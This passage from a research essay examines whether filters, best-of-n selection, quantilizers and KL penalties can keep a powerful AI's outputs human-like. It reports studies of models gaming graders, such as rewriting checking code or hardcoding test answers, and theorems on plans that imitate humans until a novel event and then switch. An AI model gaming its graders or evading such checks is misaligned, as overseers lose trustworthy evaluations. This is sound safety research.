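Now suppose the same filter checks a planner that solves problems in its own way and produces something human-like only once in a thousand attempts. Of a million outputs, 999,000 are bad and 1,000 are good. The filter passes 19,980 of the bad ones and 800 of the good ones. It still rejects 98% of the bad outputs, but about 96% of the outputs that pass are bad.

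| Share of all outputs that are bad | Share of passing outputs that are bad | Average attempts until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0025% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 18% | 10 |
| 99% | 71% | 36 |
| 99.9% | 96% | 48 |

In every row, the filter divides the number of bad outputs per good one by the same factor, b/a, which is 40 here. For the planner, the number falls from 999 to about 25. To get the bad share of the outputs that pass down to 1%, the filter would have to pass only about 1 in 124,000 of the planner's bad outputs.

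How much this matters depends on what happens after a rejection. If the planner gives up after one attempt, it delivers nothing about 98% of the time and something bad about 2% of the time. If it keeps trying until an output passes, it always delivers something, and that output is bad 96% of the time. Each retry gives the critic another chance to make a mistake, even though its accuracy stays the same. Even with a limit of ten attempts, the planner would have an 18% chance of delivering a bad output and less than a 1% chance of delivering a good one.

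A superintelligence might well resemble the planner. Unless its training favours human methods, it has no particular reason to use them, and some problems may have hardly any solutions a human could have found. An imitator faced with such a problem would usually fail as a human would, and its failure would pass the filter. But if users also discard answers that don't work, they discard these human-like failures, and the few answers left are much more likely to be inhuman.

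If the system has no bad intentions, most of the inhuman outputs that pass by accident may be odd rather than harmful. But the filter is meant to spare people from having to judge whether an inhuman output is harmful, and with the planner it would hardly ever do so.

### Retrying in practice

Programmers have run into the same problem with automatic tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) asked whether a weak language model could match a strong one by writing program after program until one passed. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each task in a standard set of programming problems, kept the solutions that passed the original tests, and then ran much more thorough tests on those to see which were correct.

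When weaker models' programs passed the tests, they were more often wrong. For several models, this happened so often that even unlimited attempts could not make them as accurate as a single attempt by GPT-4o. The experiment didn't train any model against the tests. The weaker models produced more wrong programs, and the tests missed some of them.

Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts were worthwhile if a wrong program did some harm. The best number was often below ten, even if computing power was free. When a wrong program did more harm than a correct one did good, the best number for a weak model could be zero. Part of the reason is that tasks that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes on a hard task is more likely to be wrong.

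A superintelligence would be very good at programming but could be weak at producing human-like work, which is the skill that matters for passing a human-likeness filter. The tasks on which it needed the most attempts would tend to be those with the fewest human-like solutions.

Developers could at least treat a very low pass rate as a warning and refuse to use the system. If only about 2% of a system's outputs pass, and the critic passes about 2% of bad outputs in tests, then nearly everything that passes could be a mistake. This check only works if developers know how often the critic passes bad outputs, and that rate can be much higher on unfamiliar inputs, as with the digit classifier that accepted 98% of random noise.

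### Choosing the highest score

A filter with a threshold treats all outputs that pass alike. Developers could instead generate n outputs and keep the one that scores highest, a method called best-of-n. The selection pressure increases with n, even though the system's parameters stay the same.

The optimizer's curse, which Turner and Baker used in their argument about graders, applies here too. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that it occurs even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose three outputs are equally human-like, with a true value of 0, and the critic's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be too high by 0.85 on average. With ten outputs it will be too high by 1.54, and with a thousand, by 3.24.

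Selection is more useful when outputs really differ in human-likeness. Suppose true human-likeness also has a standard deviation of 1 across outputs, and both it and the critic's errors are normally distributed. The best-scoring of a thousand outputs will then score about 4.6 on average, of which 2.3 is true human-likeness and 2.3 is error. Although half the score is error, the chosen output is still much more human-like than a typical one, and choosing from more outputs would make it more so.

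Researchers usually measure the amount of selection by the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the system's original ones. To calculate this for best-of-n, rank all possible outputs by score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest. A single random output is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its probability density is nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

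∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ log(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Many papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper limit. If a system has two possible outputs and produces each half the time, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact if every output is so unlikely that the same one rarely comes up twice in n samples.

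### Rare but enormous errors

Assuming a bell curve is optimistic because it makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose the critic also has a glitch that adds 10 points to one output in 10,000, regardless of how human-like it is. With n = 10, the glitch hardly ever comes up, and the chosen output has an average true value of about 1.1. With n = 1,000, the average rises to about 2.1. With n = 10,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one output has the glitch, and an output with the glitch is then almost always chosen, so the average true value falls back to about 1.1.

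*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) derives a general rule for a filter that keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold t. It treats each score as V + X, where V is the output's true value and X is the critic's error, and assumes that V and X are independent. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x increases.

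If the errors are heavy-tailed and V has sufficiently lighter tails, then

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

If a very high score is most likely to come from one enormous error unrelated to the output's true value, V, then the outputs that pass become no better on average than outputs chosen at random as the threshold rises. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and V has no upper limit, the average V of the outputs that pass instead grows without limit. A higher threshold can therefore make a filter much better or nearly useless, depending on errors so rare that ordinary testing may never find them.

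Turning the score into a probability between 0 and 1 wouldn't prevent this. The outputs would stay in the same order, so a threshold that let through the same number of them would let through the same ones.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are critics that predict how much people will like an answer. The scores for 16,000 answers from a language model looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. One reward model's scores for random text were harder to interpret. A deliberate search found text that scored slightly higher than usual, but a language model would almost never have written it. These results are encouraging for systems that aren't looking for flaws in the critic. But the samples were far too small to reveal a one-in-a-million glitch, and the researchers doubted that real errors are independent of true value.

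### What happened to reward models

Developers commonly use reward models to train language models, so researchers have studied how much selection a reward model can be used for before its scores become unreliable. Asking people to judge every answer would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to label which answer in each pair was better, and trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then selected answers with a proxy and checked how the gold model scored them.

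As selection increased, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The researchers described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original system. For best-of-n they found

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning against the proxy,

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the improvement in the gold score, and α and β are numbers that depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao's team chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

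Best-of-n does not train against the proxy, so the fall in its curve shows that selection alone can over-optimise the proxy. Gao's team attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may learn that longer is always better, and strong selection will then favour answers that are much too long.

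Larger proxies and more training data helped. The researchers also estimated the benefit of retraining the proxy during reinforcement learning. Their formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k from k rounds of retraining, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. Cannell's proposal to keep retraining the critic should therefore help, though with diminishing returns.

Making the system itself larger had little effect on how much it exploited the proxy. A system with 6 billion parameters gave better answers than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is some evidence against the idea that more capable systems automatically exploit critics more. But it comes from only two sizes of system, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail for systems that can manipulate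 the proxy deliberately, which theirs could not.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) try to find the best point to stop increasing selection. They say that as selection increases, true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They present a theorem that quality can change direction at most once, but this can't hold for every critic. In the glitch example, quality rises, falls, and rises again once n is so large that several outputs have the glitch and the most human-like of them tends to be chosen.

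Khalaf and colleagues also developed a method that adjusts the amount of selection to maximize true quality. It needs a sample of outputs for which both the critic's score and the true quality are known. Developers could get such a sample for ordinary writing, but they would have no reliable measure of true quality for superhuman plans.

In 2026 researchers worked out how the amount of useful selection depends on the critic's training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled answers as having normally distributed true values and proved that the largest possible improvement is roughly proportional to

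√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the critic and K is the permitted KL divergence. Early on, K is the smaller of the two, and more selection helps. Once K passes log M, the critic has no more information to offer, and further selection mostly favours its mistakes. Because the KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n, the number of outputs worth choosing between can grow no faster than roughly in proportion to M.

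They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and best-of-n with n up to 8,192. As they increased the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gold score followed the predicted curve closely, even when they added enough noise to change a third of the comparisons. Taken literally, the formula means that doubling the greatest improvement possible with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. A human-likeness critic learns from labelled examples instead of comparisons, but its data also limit how much selection it can support. Collecting more human writing would raise that limit slowly.

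### Limiting selection with quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit the damage from selection without knowing what the critic gets wrong. Her "quantilizer", described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks the actions by how useful they seem and picks one at random from the top share q. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

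Let γ(x) be the probability of action x in the base distribution and Q(x) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding everything outside the top share q makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before, so

Q(x) ≤ γ(x)/q

Now let c(x) be the harm that action x would do, which can be any number that isn't negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all actions gives

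E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c]/q

The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that from the base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times. The proof doesn't use the ranking, so the limit holds however wrong the ranking is. No other method can guarantee the same limit and get more apparent usefulness. If a method made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, it would exceed the limit if all the harm came from that action.

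A filter that retries until something passes is a quantilizer. It ranks outputs by the critic's score, the system's own outputs are the base distribution, and q is the pass rate. The imitator from the start of this section has a pass rate of about 0.8, so filtering can increase its share of bad outputs by a factor of at most 1.25, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800. This limit holds even if an enemy designed the critic. For the planner, the limit is useless, because its pass rate is about 1 in 48 and nearly all its outputs were bad before filtering.

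Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. An output can't be chosen unless it is among the n candidates, so it is at most n times as likely as in a single sample. If an imitator produced something catastrophic once in a billion outputs, choosing the best of a thousand would raise the risk to at most one in a million.

A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection, because it restricts the average change rather than the change to each output. Raising the probability of a single output from one in a billion to 1% makes it ten million times as likely but adds only about 0.15 to the KL divergence. Choosing the better of two outputs normally adds more. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues proved a theorem about agents constrained this way.

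Taylor's guarantee depends on the base distribution being safe, but a base distribution that comes from an imperfect imitator includes the imitator's mistakes. The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes six decisions in a row can make a particular sequence of actions up to a million times as likely as it is under the base distribution, which matters if harmless steps add up to a harmful plan. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but must assume that the costs of different decisions are independent.

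Ryan Carey's 2019 post *When to use quantilization* examines another assumption, that effects missing from the usefulness ranking can only be harmful. An ordinary action could lead to enormous benefits or enormous harms through a long chain of events. If some of the missing effects are very good, the quantilizer might discard the actions that cause them and keep the harmful ones. Copying the base distribution preserves the balance between benefits and harms, but selecting from it may not, so only pure imitation would come with a guarantee.

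Carey also points out that quantilization is useful only if doing somewhat better than a human is enough. A smaller q allows better results but weakens the guarantee, and no q can produce a plan that the base distribution never contains. Carey thought it was still open whether any important task would meet these conditions.

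## Whether a model of human behaviour can rule out inhuman plans in new situations

An imitator assigns a probability to every possible output, so developers could use one as the critic and discard any output whose probability is too low. But a superintelligence will face situations that nobody in the training data faced, and the imitator's probabilities in those situations will be guesses.

Developers already use imitators in a milder way. When they train a language model with reinforcement learning, they often add a KL penalty for departing from the original model, which only predicted human writing. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the quantity to maximise as

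E[r(x)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here r(x) is the reward for output x, π is the system in training, π₀ is the imitator and β is the weight of the penalty. They show that the best possible system is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The system starts with the imitator's probabilities and increases those of outputs that earn more. If the imitator finds two outputs equally likely, then only the reward decides between them, as *GARDO* (2025) points out. With β = 0.1, one extra point of reward makes an output e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. An inhuman output that the imitator considers a thousand times less likely than a human one would therefore still come out 22 times more likely if it earned one point more.

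KL divergence offers some protection because it is infinite if the system ever does something to which the imitator assigns zero probability. Total variation distance, another common measure, doesn't have this property. If developers limited that distance to 1%, the system could give a catastrophic plan a 1% chance even if a perfect imitator gave it none.

### Close to the imitator but far from the human

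In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (October 2024), Cohen and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is unreliable when the imitator only approximates the human.

Cohen and colleagues' first proposition is that a system's KL divergence from a human can be infinite however close the system and the human both are to the imitator. Suppose a human shows a coin and always shows tails. The imitator has seen a limited number of examples, so it gives heads a 1% chance. A system that copies the imitator exactly then shows heads 1% of the time. The system's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the human's divergence from the imitator is −log 0.99, or about 0.01. But the system's divergence from the human is infinite, because the system sometimes does what the human never does.

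Training an imitator of human behaviour does little to rule out actions people never take, because it mainly keeps the human's KL divergence from the imitator small. The imitator loses a lot of accuracy by giving a low probability to something people did, but hardly any by giving a small probability to something they never do. A system that benefits from such an action can then make it much more likely while keeping its own KL divergence from the imitator small.

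### A plan that waits for something new

The paper's main theorem shows how much a system could gain from the uncertainty of an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program that could predict human actions. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. The imitator then multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave to the actions so far, and predicts by taking a weighted average of the programs' predictions. This method, called Solomonoff induction, cannot be computed exactly, but theorists often use it as a model of an ideal learner.

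Let K(·) be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something. Suppose an event E happens for the first time, after a history h. Let U be the system's reward function and v any amount of reward below the highest it could expect. The theorem says that some way of acting, π, earns more than v while satisfying

KL(π‖ξ) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) + d

measured in bits. Here ξ is the imitator, ξ(h) is the probability it gave to the history, and d is a constant for the code that carries out the plan. The third term is there because the search for a good enough plan needs that number as an input. Call the whole right-hand side Δ.

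The proof gives every model of the human a twin:

1. Write a program that searches for a plan earning more than v.
2. Take any model of the human that the imitator considers. Its twin makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts that the human will follow the reward-seeking plan.
3. The twin's program needs at most Δ extra bits, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
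4. Until E happens, the two make identical predictions, so their weights change by the same factor. No amount of past data can tell them apart.
5. Since every model has a twin, the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight when E happens.
6. The imitator therefore gives every course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking plan gives it. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is never more than Δ bits, so neither is its average, which is the KL divergence.

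The proof doesn't depend on how the humans behaved. Even if they were extremely careful, the imitator can't rule out that they would have behaved differently after E. E also doesn't have to happen immediately. The system can imitate people, which adds nothing to its KL divergence, until something new happens, and then switch.

Suppose Δ is 300 bits, with 50 for the reward function, 100 for the event, 50 for the third term and 100 for the constant. If the plan is deterministic, the imitator must assign it a probability of at least 2^−300, or about 1 in 10^90. An imitator acting by itself would never produce the plan by chance.

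A filter might still let the plan through, because any particular long piece of human work is also extremely improbable. If each letter of English carries about one bit of information, a document of 5,000 letters has a probability of around 2^−5,000. A threshold low enough to accept that document would also accept the plan. Dividing by length wouldn't help, since 300 bits over a million actions is only 0.0003 bits per action.

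A better filter might check for a sudden burst of unlikely actions. Much of the 300 bits could come at the switch, after which the imitator gives the rest of the plan a high probability. The theorem limits only the total number of bits, so it doesn't show that such a filter would miss the switch. But people also behave unexpectedly when something new happens, so a filter that rejected every such burst would often reject human behaviour too.

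### How slowly more data helps

More training data doesn't change the bound directly. It can help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, which raises K(E). But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The proof uses the passing of time. Reaching step T is always a new event, and describing it takes about as many bits as describing the number T. Some huge numbers, such as 10^100, have short descriptions, so there is always a future step that is easy to describe. Even if the length of the shortest such description grew as fast as the logarithm of time, going from a million steps to a billion would add only about 10 bits, and in the long run it grows far more slowly than that.

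Waiting for step 10^100 isn't a practical strategy, so we can infer little from the proposition alone about any system with a limited lifetime. The paper's everyday comparisons are more persuasive. Developers of self-driving cars have enormous amounts of data and still encounter new road conditions. A superintelligence that invents new technology would presumably create unprecedented situations itself.

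### The teacher who said nothing

Cohen and colleagues also looked for signs of the problem in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The version trained only to predict text wrote the student's lines in a conversation between a teacher and a student, and a copy trained with reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. After each reply from the student, another model, DistilBERT, rated how positive the reply sounded from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

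The original Mixtral also served as the imitator. The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but once the teacher found a strategy with a high reward, the penalty was too small to matter. A penalty large enough to stop this kept the teacher from learning anything. So they built the network so that it could not exceed a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for the whole conversation.

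With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which DistilBERT rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so many fit into one conversation, and the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. A budget of 10 nats was not quite enough for this, but the teacher used almost all of it to move the conversation towards silence.

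Most of the penalty came in the first few turns. After that, the imitator predicted that the silence would continue, so each further empty turn added very little. The same is true of the twins in the proof, which incur a penalty for switching to a simple pattern and almost none for continuing it.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." The trained teacher had therefore probably diverged more from real people than from the imitator.

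They then doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens and kept the same total budget, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty turns were about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20, although the lower allowance per token might be expected to make the teacher behave more normally.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations from the original model and the trained ones:

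| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original v. 10 nats | Original, 84.7% | Original, 71.0% |
| Original v. 20 nats | Original, 88.7% | Original, 96.0% |
| 10 nats v. 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

The experiment supports only part of the argument, showing that a real imitator accepts simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show, and that training can find such behaviour. Cohen and colleagues point out that it doesn't test their claim that plans with nearly the highest possible reward tend to be simple. The silence was simple, but for reasons specific to that behaviour. The experiment also didn't involve a dangerous plan or wait for an unprecedented event.

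### From the theorem to real systems

The silent teacher had also practised. Its training rewarded it for getting the most out of a budget set by this particular imitator, which is a form of training against the critic. Its example therefore doesn't show whether a system would find such behaviour without practice. The theorem doesn't settle this either. It proves that a rewarding plan exists that uses little of the budget, but gives no reason to think a system would come across one without looking. A superintelligence that wanted high reward and knew how the imitator worked might find one by reasoning. A pure imitator wouldn't be looking, and the theorem is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's argument that pure imitation is probably safe.

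Kwa and colleagues reached a similar result by another route. They prove that if the reward contains heavy-tailed errors, some systems can earn as much reward as you like while staying as close as you like to the imitator. Suppose outputs overrated by a million points have a one-in-a-trillion chance under the imitator. Raising that chance to 1 in 100,000 adds 10 points to the average reward but only about 0.00015 nats to the KL divergence. This can happen even if the imitator makes no mistakes. But Kwa and colleagues say that whether a system ends up like this depends on how training goes, and they thought other outcomes more likely. They also searched for flaws in a real reward model. Using the best text from that search 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03.

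The theorem also assumes that the imitator knows how little it knows. Real ones can make the opposite mistake, as Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. They trained neural networks to imitate experts at tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand. Each network predicted an average action and a spread around it. In situations unlike the demonstrations the spread should have widened, but it shrank almost to zero. The KL penalty contains the term

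(μ − μ₀)² / 2σ₀²

where μ and μ₀ are the average actions of the system and the imitator, and σ₀ is the imitator's spread. If the averages differ by 1, this term is 0.5 when σ₀ = 1 but 5,000 when σ₀ = 0.01.

A critic like that would probably reject a strange plan, but it would also reject most sensible responses to a new situation and approve only its own confident guess. Rudner and colleagues replaced the networks with a statistical model that becomes less certain away from the demonstrations, and the systems learned much better. But that uncertainty also weakens the penalty in new situations, and the theorem relies on this weakness. Mixtral readily continues a silent conversation, which suggests that language models are closer to the theorem's imitator than the robot networks were.

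In 2024 Cohen and colleagues wrote that all the leading language models were trained with a KL penalty. Since then, some developers have weakened the penalty or dropped it. According to *ARMOR* (2026), standard practice now uses very small penalties, and a large one discourages good and bad changes alike. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) describes a medical model whose main training had no such penalty. In a side test with small penalties, the model still took only seven or eight training steps to learn synthetic medical facts that it had initially been very unlikely to produce, so penalties this small do little to keep a model human-like.

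In an online discussion of Cohen and colleagues' work, one reader compared the silent teacher to an adversarial image. In this comparison, the imitator's probability corresponds to the limit on how much an attacker may change the picture. The reader suggested checking that an output looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole. A summary such as "the teacher never speaks" would look odd even if each empty turn didn't. This seems worth trying, though nobody in the discussion had tested it.

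### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is to change the imitator. They would use the one that Cohen and Hutter developed with Neel Nanda, which underestimates the probability of every action and asks a human what to do when its models disagree. It keeps a set of the most credible models of the human. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. For each action a, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it:

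ν_α(a) = min over the set of ν(a)

If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability.

In the coin example, one credible model says that the person never shows heads, so the imitator gives heads a probability of zero. The same thing happens to the reward-seeking plan in the theorem. The twins may still be in the set, but so is the true model of the human, and if the human would never follow the plan, the minimum is zero. More generally, if the set contains the true model μ, then ν_α(a) ≤ μ(a) for every action, and so

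KL(π‖ν_α) ≥ KL(π‖μ)

A system that stays close to this imitator must therefore be at least as close to the human. The paper describes the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the imitator with a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. For each request, she specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The imitator chooses among about half a million models of her habits. After 1,000 steps, the credible models put the probability of one combination of features for one client at between 0.11 and 0.44, and the imitator used the lowest value. Clients made requests in about 12,300 of the 32,768 steps, and the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

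The general guarantees are much weaker than this suggests. The probability that the set always contains the true model is at least 1 − α/w, where w is that model's starting weight. If w is one in a million, α = 10^−8 makes this probability at least 99%. But with those values and only two possible actions, the proven upper limit on requests for help is about 5 × 10^31. The limit does ensure that requests become rarer over time, and the travel agent example shows that the actual number can be far lower.

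Cohen announced the imitator online in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), where Christiano questioned whether it would ask questions too often. Christiano imagined N models of the human, only one of them correct, and N decisions that could each go catastrophically wrong. At one unknown decision, all the wrong models output the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a single wrong model counts against the right action. The imitator can't tell these cases apart, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions could therefore grow in proportion to 1/w, and Christiano thought w might be smaller than 2^−(10^14).

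Cohen found this scenario far-fetched, because real data would quickly rule out a large share of the wrong models at once. Both agreed that what matters after this is the weight left on treacherous models, which predict correctly until a chosen moment, relative to the true one. Christiano said it wouldn't surprise him if the true model took 100 bits more to describe than a treacherous one, which would give it 2^100 times less weight. Cohen expected the treacherous model to be longer, since it has to predict what the human would do and also determine when to deviate. The twins in the theorem fit that description. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its parts, for example if it generates the part by running something simpler. Neither could measure the lengths of such models, so the question stayed open.

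In practice, nobody knows how to build this imitator for a system as complex as a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of differently trained models might approximate the set of candidate models, but they wouldn't rely on it where a catastrophe could happen, because the group might leave out an important possibility. The mathematics also requires the set to include an exact model of the human, which is unrealistic.

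### Treating novelty as a danger

Later work tries to get similar protection without keeping the system close to an imitator. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe a system that maximises reward but hands control to a trusted mentor, human or AI, when its expected reward is too low. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it allow for rewards as low as −L, where L is very large. The mentor takes over whenever the expected reward falls to −1 or below.

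The safety proof uses the same twins for the opposite purpose. Every model of the world has a twin in which all rewards become −L once a certain new event happens. Past data can't rule the twins out. If they hold a share p of the total weight when the event happens, the system expects at most

1 − (L + 1)p

so it hands over control once L + 1 reaches 2/p. An event whose twins take 300 extra bits would require an L of around 10^90. With L that large, the system will never be the first to cause any event that simple. Either a mentor causes it first, or it doesn't happen. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the system eventually does about as well as its best mentor or better, while mentors step in less and less often.

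This system, like Solomonoff induction, can't be computed exactly. It might also build a successor that lacks this restraint and that the mentors can't stop. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) presents another way to learn from a mentor, with guarantees for both safety and reward. But the method needs a measure of how similar two situations are, and its guarantees weaken exponentially with the number of features needed to describe a situation.

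Developers can also train the reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), language models trained on such a model's scores did well even without a KL penalty, whereas those trained on an ordinary reward model's scores did badly without one. This is encouraging for current systems, though the experiment didn't involve answers beyond human ability.

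Such answers are a problem for all these methods, as they are for quantilizers. A reader discussing Cohen and colleagues' work pointed out that people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behaviour may limit a superhuman system, and hope for "decently-superhuman performance" without catastrophe. Ebtekar and Cohen's system has the same limitation. It treats good and bad surprises alike, so it may never be allowed to achieve a result that requires more skill than any mentor has.

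## Whether skill at gaming graders carries over to unfamiliar ones

Developers train most current language models on large numbers of automatically graded tasks, so a model that meets a new grader has already trained against many others. Researchers have run many experiments on how such models behave with graders they haven't practised on. Most of these graders were programming tests, not judges of human-likeness, but the results help to show whether a system needs practice on a particular grader before it will game it.

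Models do game unfamiliar graders, at rates from 0% to nearly 100%. There are three possible explanations:

- The model has a habit. Its training rewarded it for gaming other graders, and it carries on with the new one. The rate should then depend on its training.
- The model makes a plan. It works out from what it knows about the new grader that gaming would succeed. The rate should then depend on how much it can find out and how hard it thinks.
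- The model copies examples. Its context, meaning the text it is working from, shows someone else gaming the grader, and it does the same. The rate should then fall when the examples disappear.

A pure imitator has never earned a reward for gaming anything, but it could still make plans or copy examples.

### Habits from earlier training

In an early experiment, Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, 2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets of multiple-choice questions whose scoring rewarded mild gaming, such as agreeing with the opinion the user had just expressed. The model answered each question five times, and the researchers trained it on the highest-scoring answer. After 15 rounds, it gamed four unfamiliar sets of questions, which offered chances for more serious misbehaviour, 2.6 times as often as before. The increase ranged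 from 1 to 19 percentage points across these sets. The model also reasoned more often about how it would be evaluated.

Denison and colleagues went further the same year, training models on a series of tasks that required increasingly sophisticated gaming. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports that this made the models game the remaining tasks more often and could lead them to tamper with the reward itself. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes two similar studies from 2025. In one, Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of low-stakes gaming, and the models then gamed new tasks and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ways. In the other, Anthropic found that a model that learned to game coding tasks during reinforcement learning could go on to sabotage work or pretend to share its developers'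 goals. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports that gaming real coding problems leads to deceptive behaviour elsewhere.

These results leave open whether models learn a general habit or a few tricks that work in several places. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence for a general habit. The researchers gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the code that checked the answer in another. A model could solve the puzzle, or it could rewrite either file so that a wrong answer passed. When the researchers trained eight models on the puzzles with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. They then trained models that had not cheated to copy about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which were cheats. After the same reinforcement learning, one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on more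 than 96% of the puzzles.

Khalifa and colleagues then gave the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, showing them up to three of each problem's tests and hiding the rest. Among the Qwen model's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that were cheats rose from 3% before the training to 38% after it. For a related model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share rose from 4% to 41%. The inclination to cheat carried over from the puzzles, though the method changed. The Qwen model had cheated on the puzzles by rewriting the checking code, whereas on HumanEval the models mostly wrote the expected answers into their programs.

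The rewards for cheating must account for much of the increase, though reinforcement learning might have caused some increase without them. When Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for cheating on the puzzles and kept the rest of the training the same, the same Qwen model's rate on HumanEval fell from 38% to as little as 15%.

Gaming learned on one task can also spread to tasks that have little in common with it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming coding tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%.

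Learning how to game graders doesn't always make a model inclined to do it. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers collected 26 types of flawed programming test, trained models on examples of how to exploit 13 of them, and then tested the models on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited the flaws about 25% of the time, but Qwen did so less than 5% of the time. This supports the view that a system able to fool a critic may have no inclination to, but developers can't count on that.

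### Plans worked out on the spot

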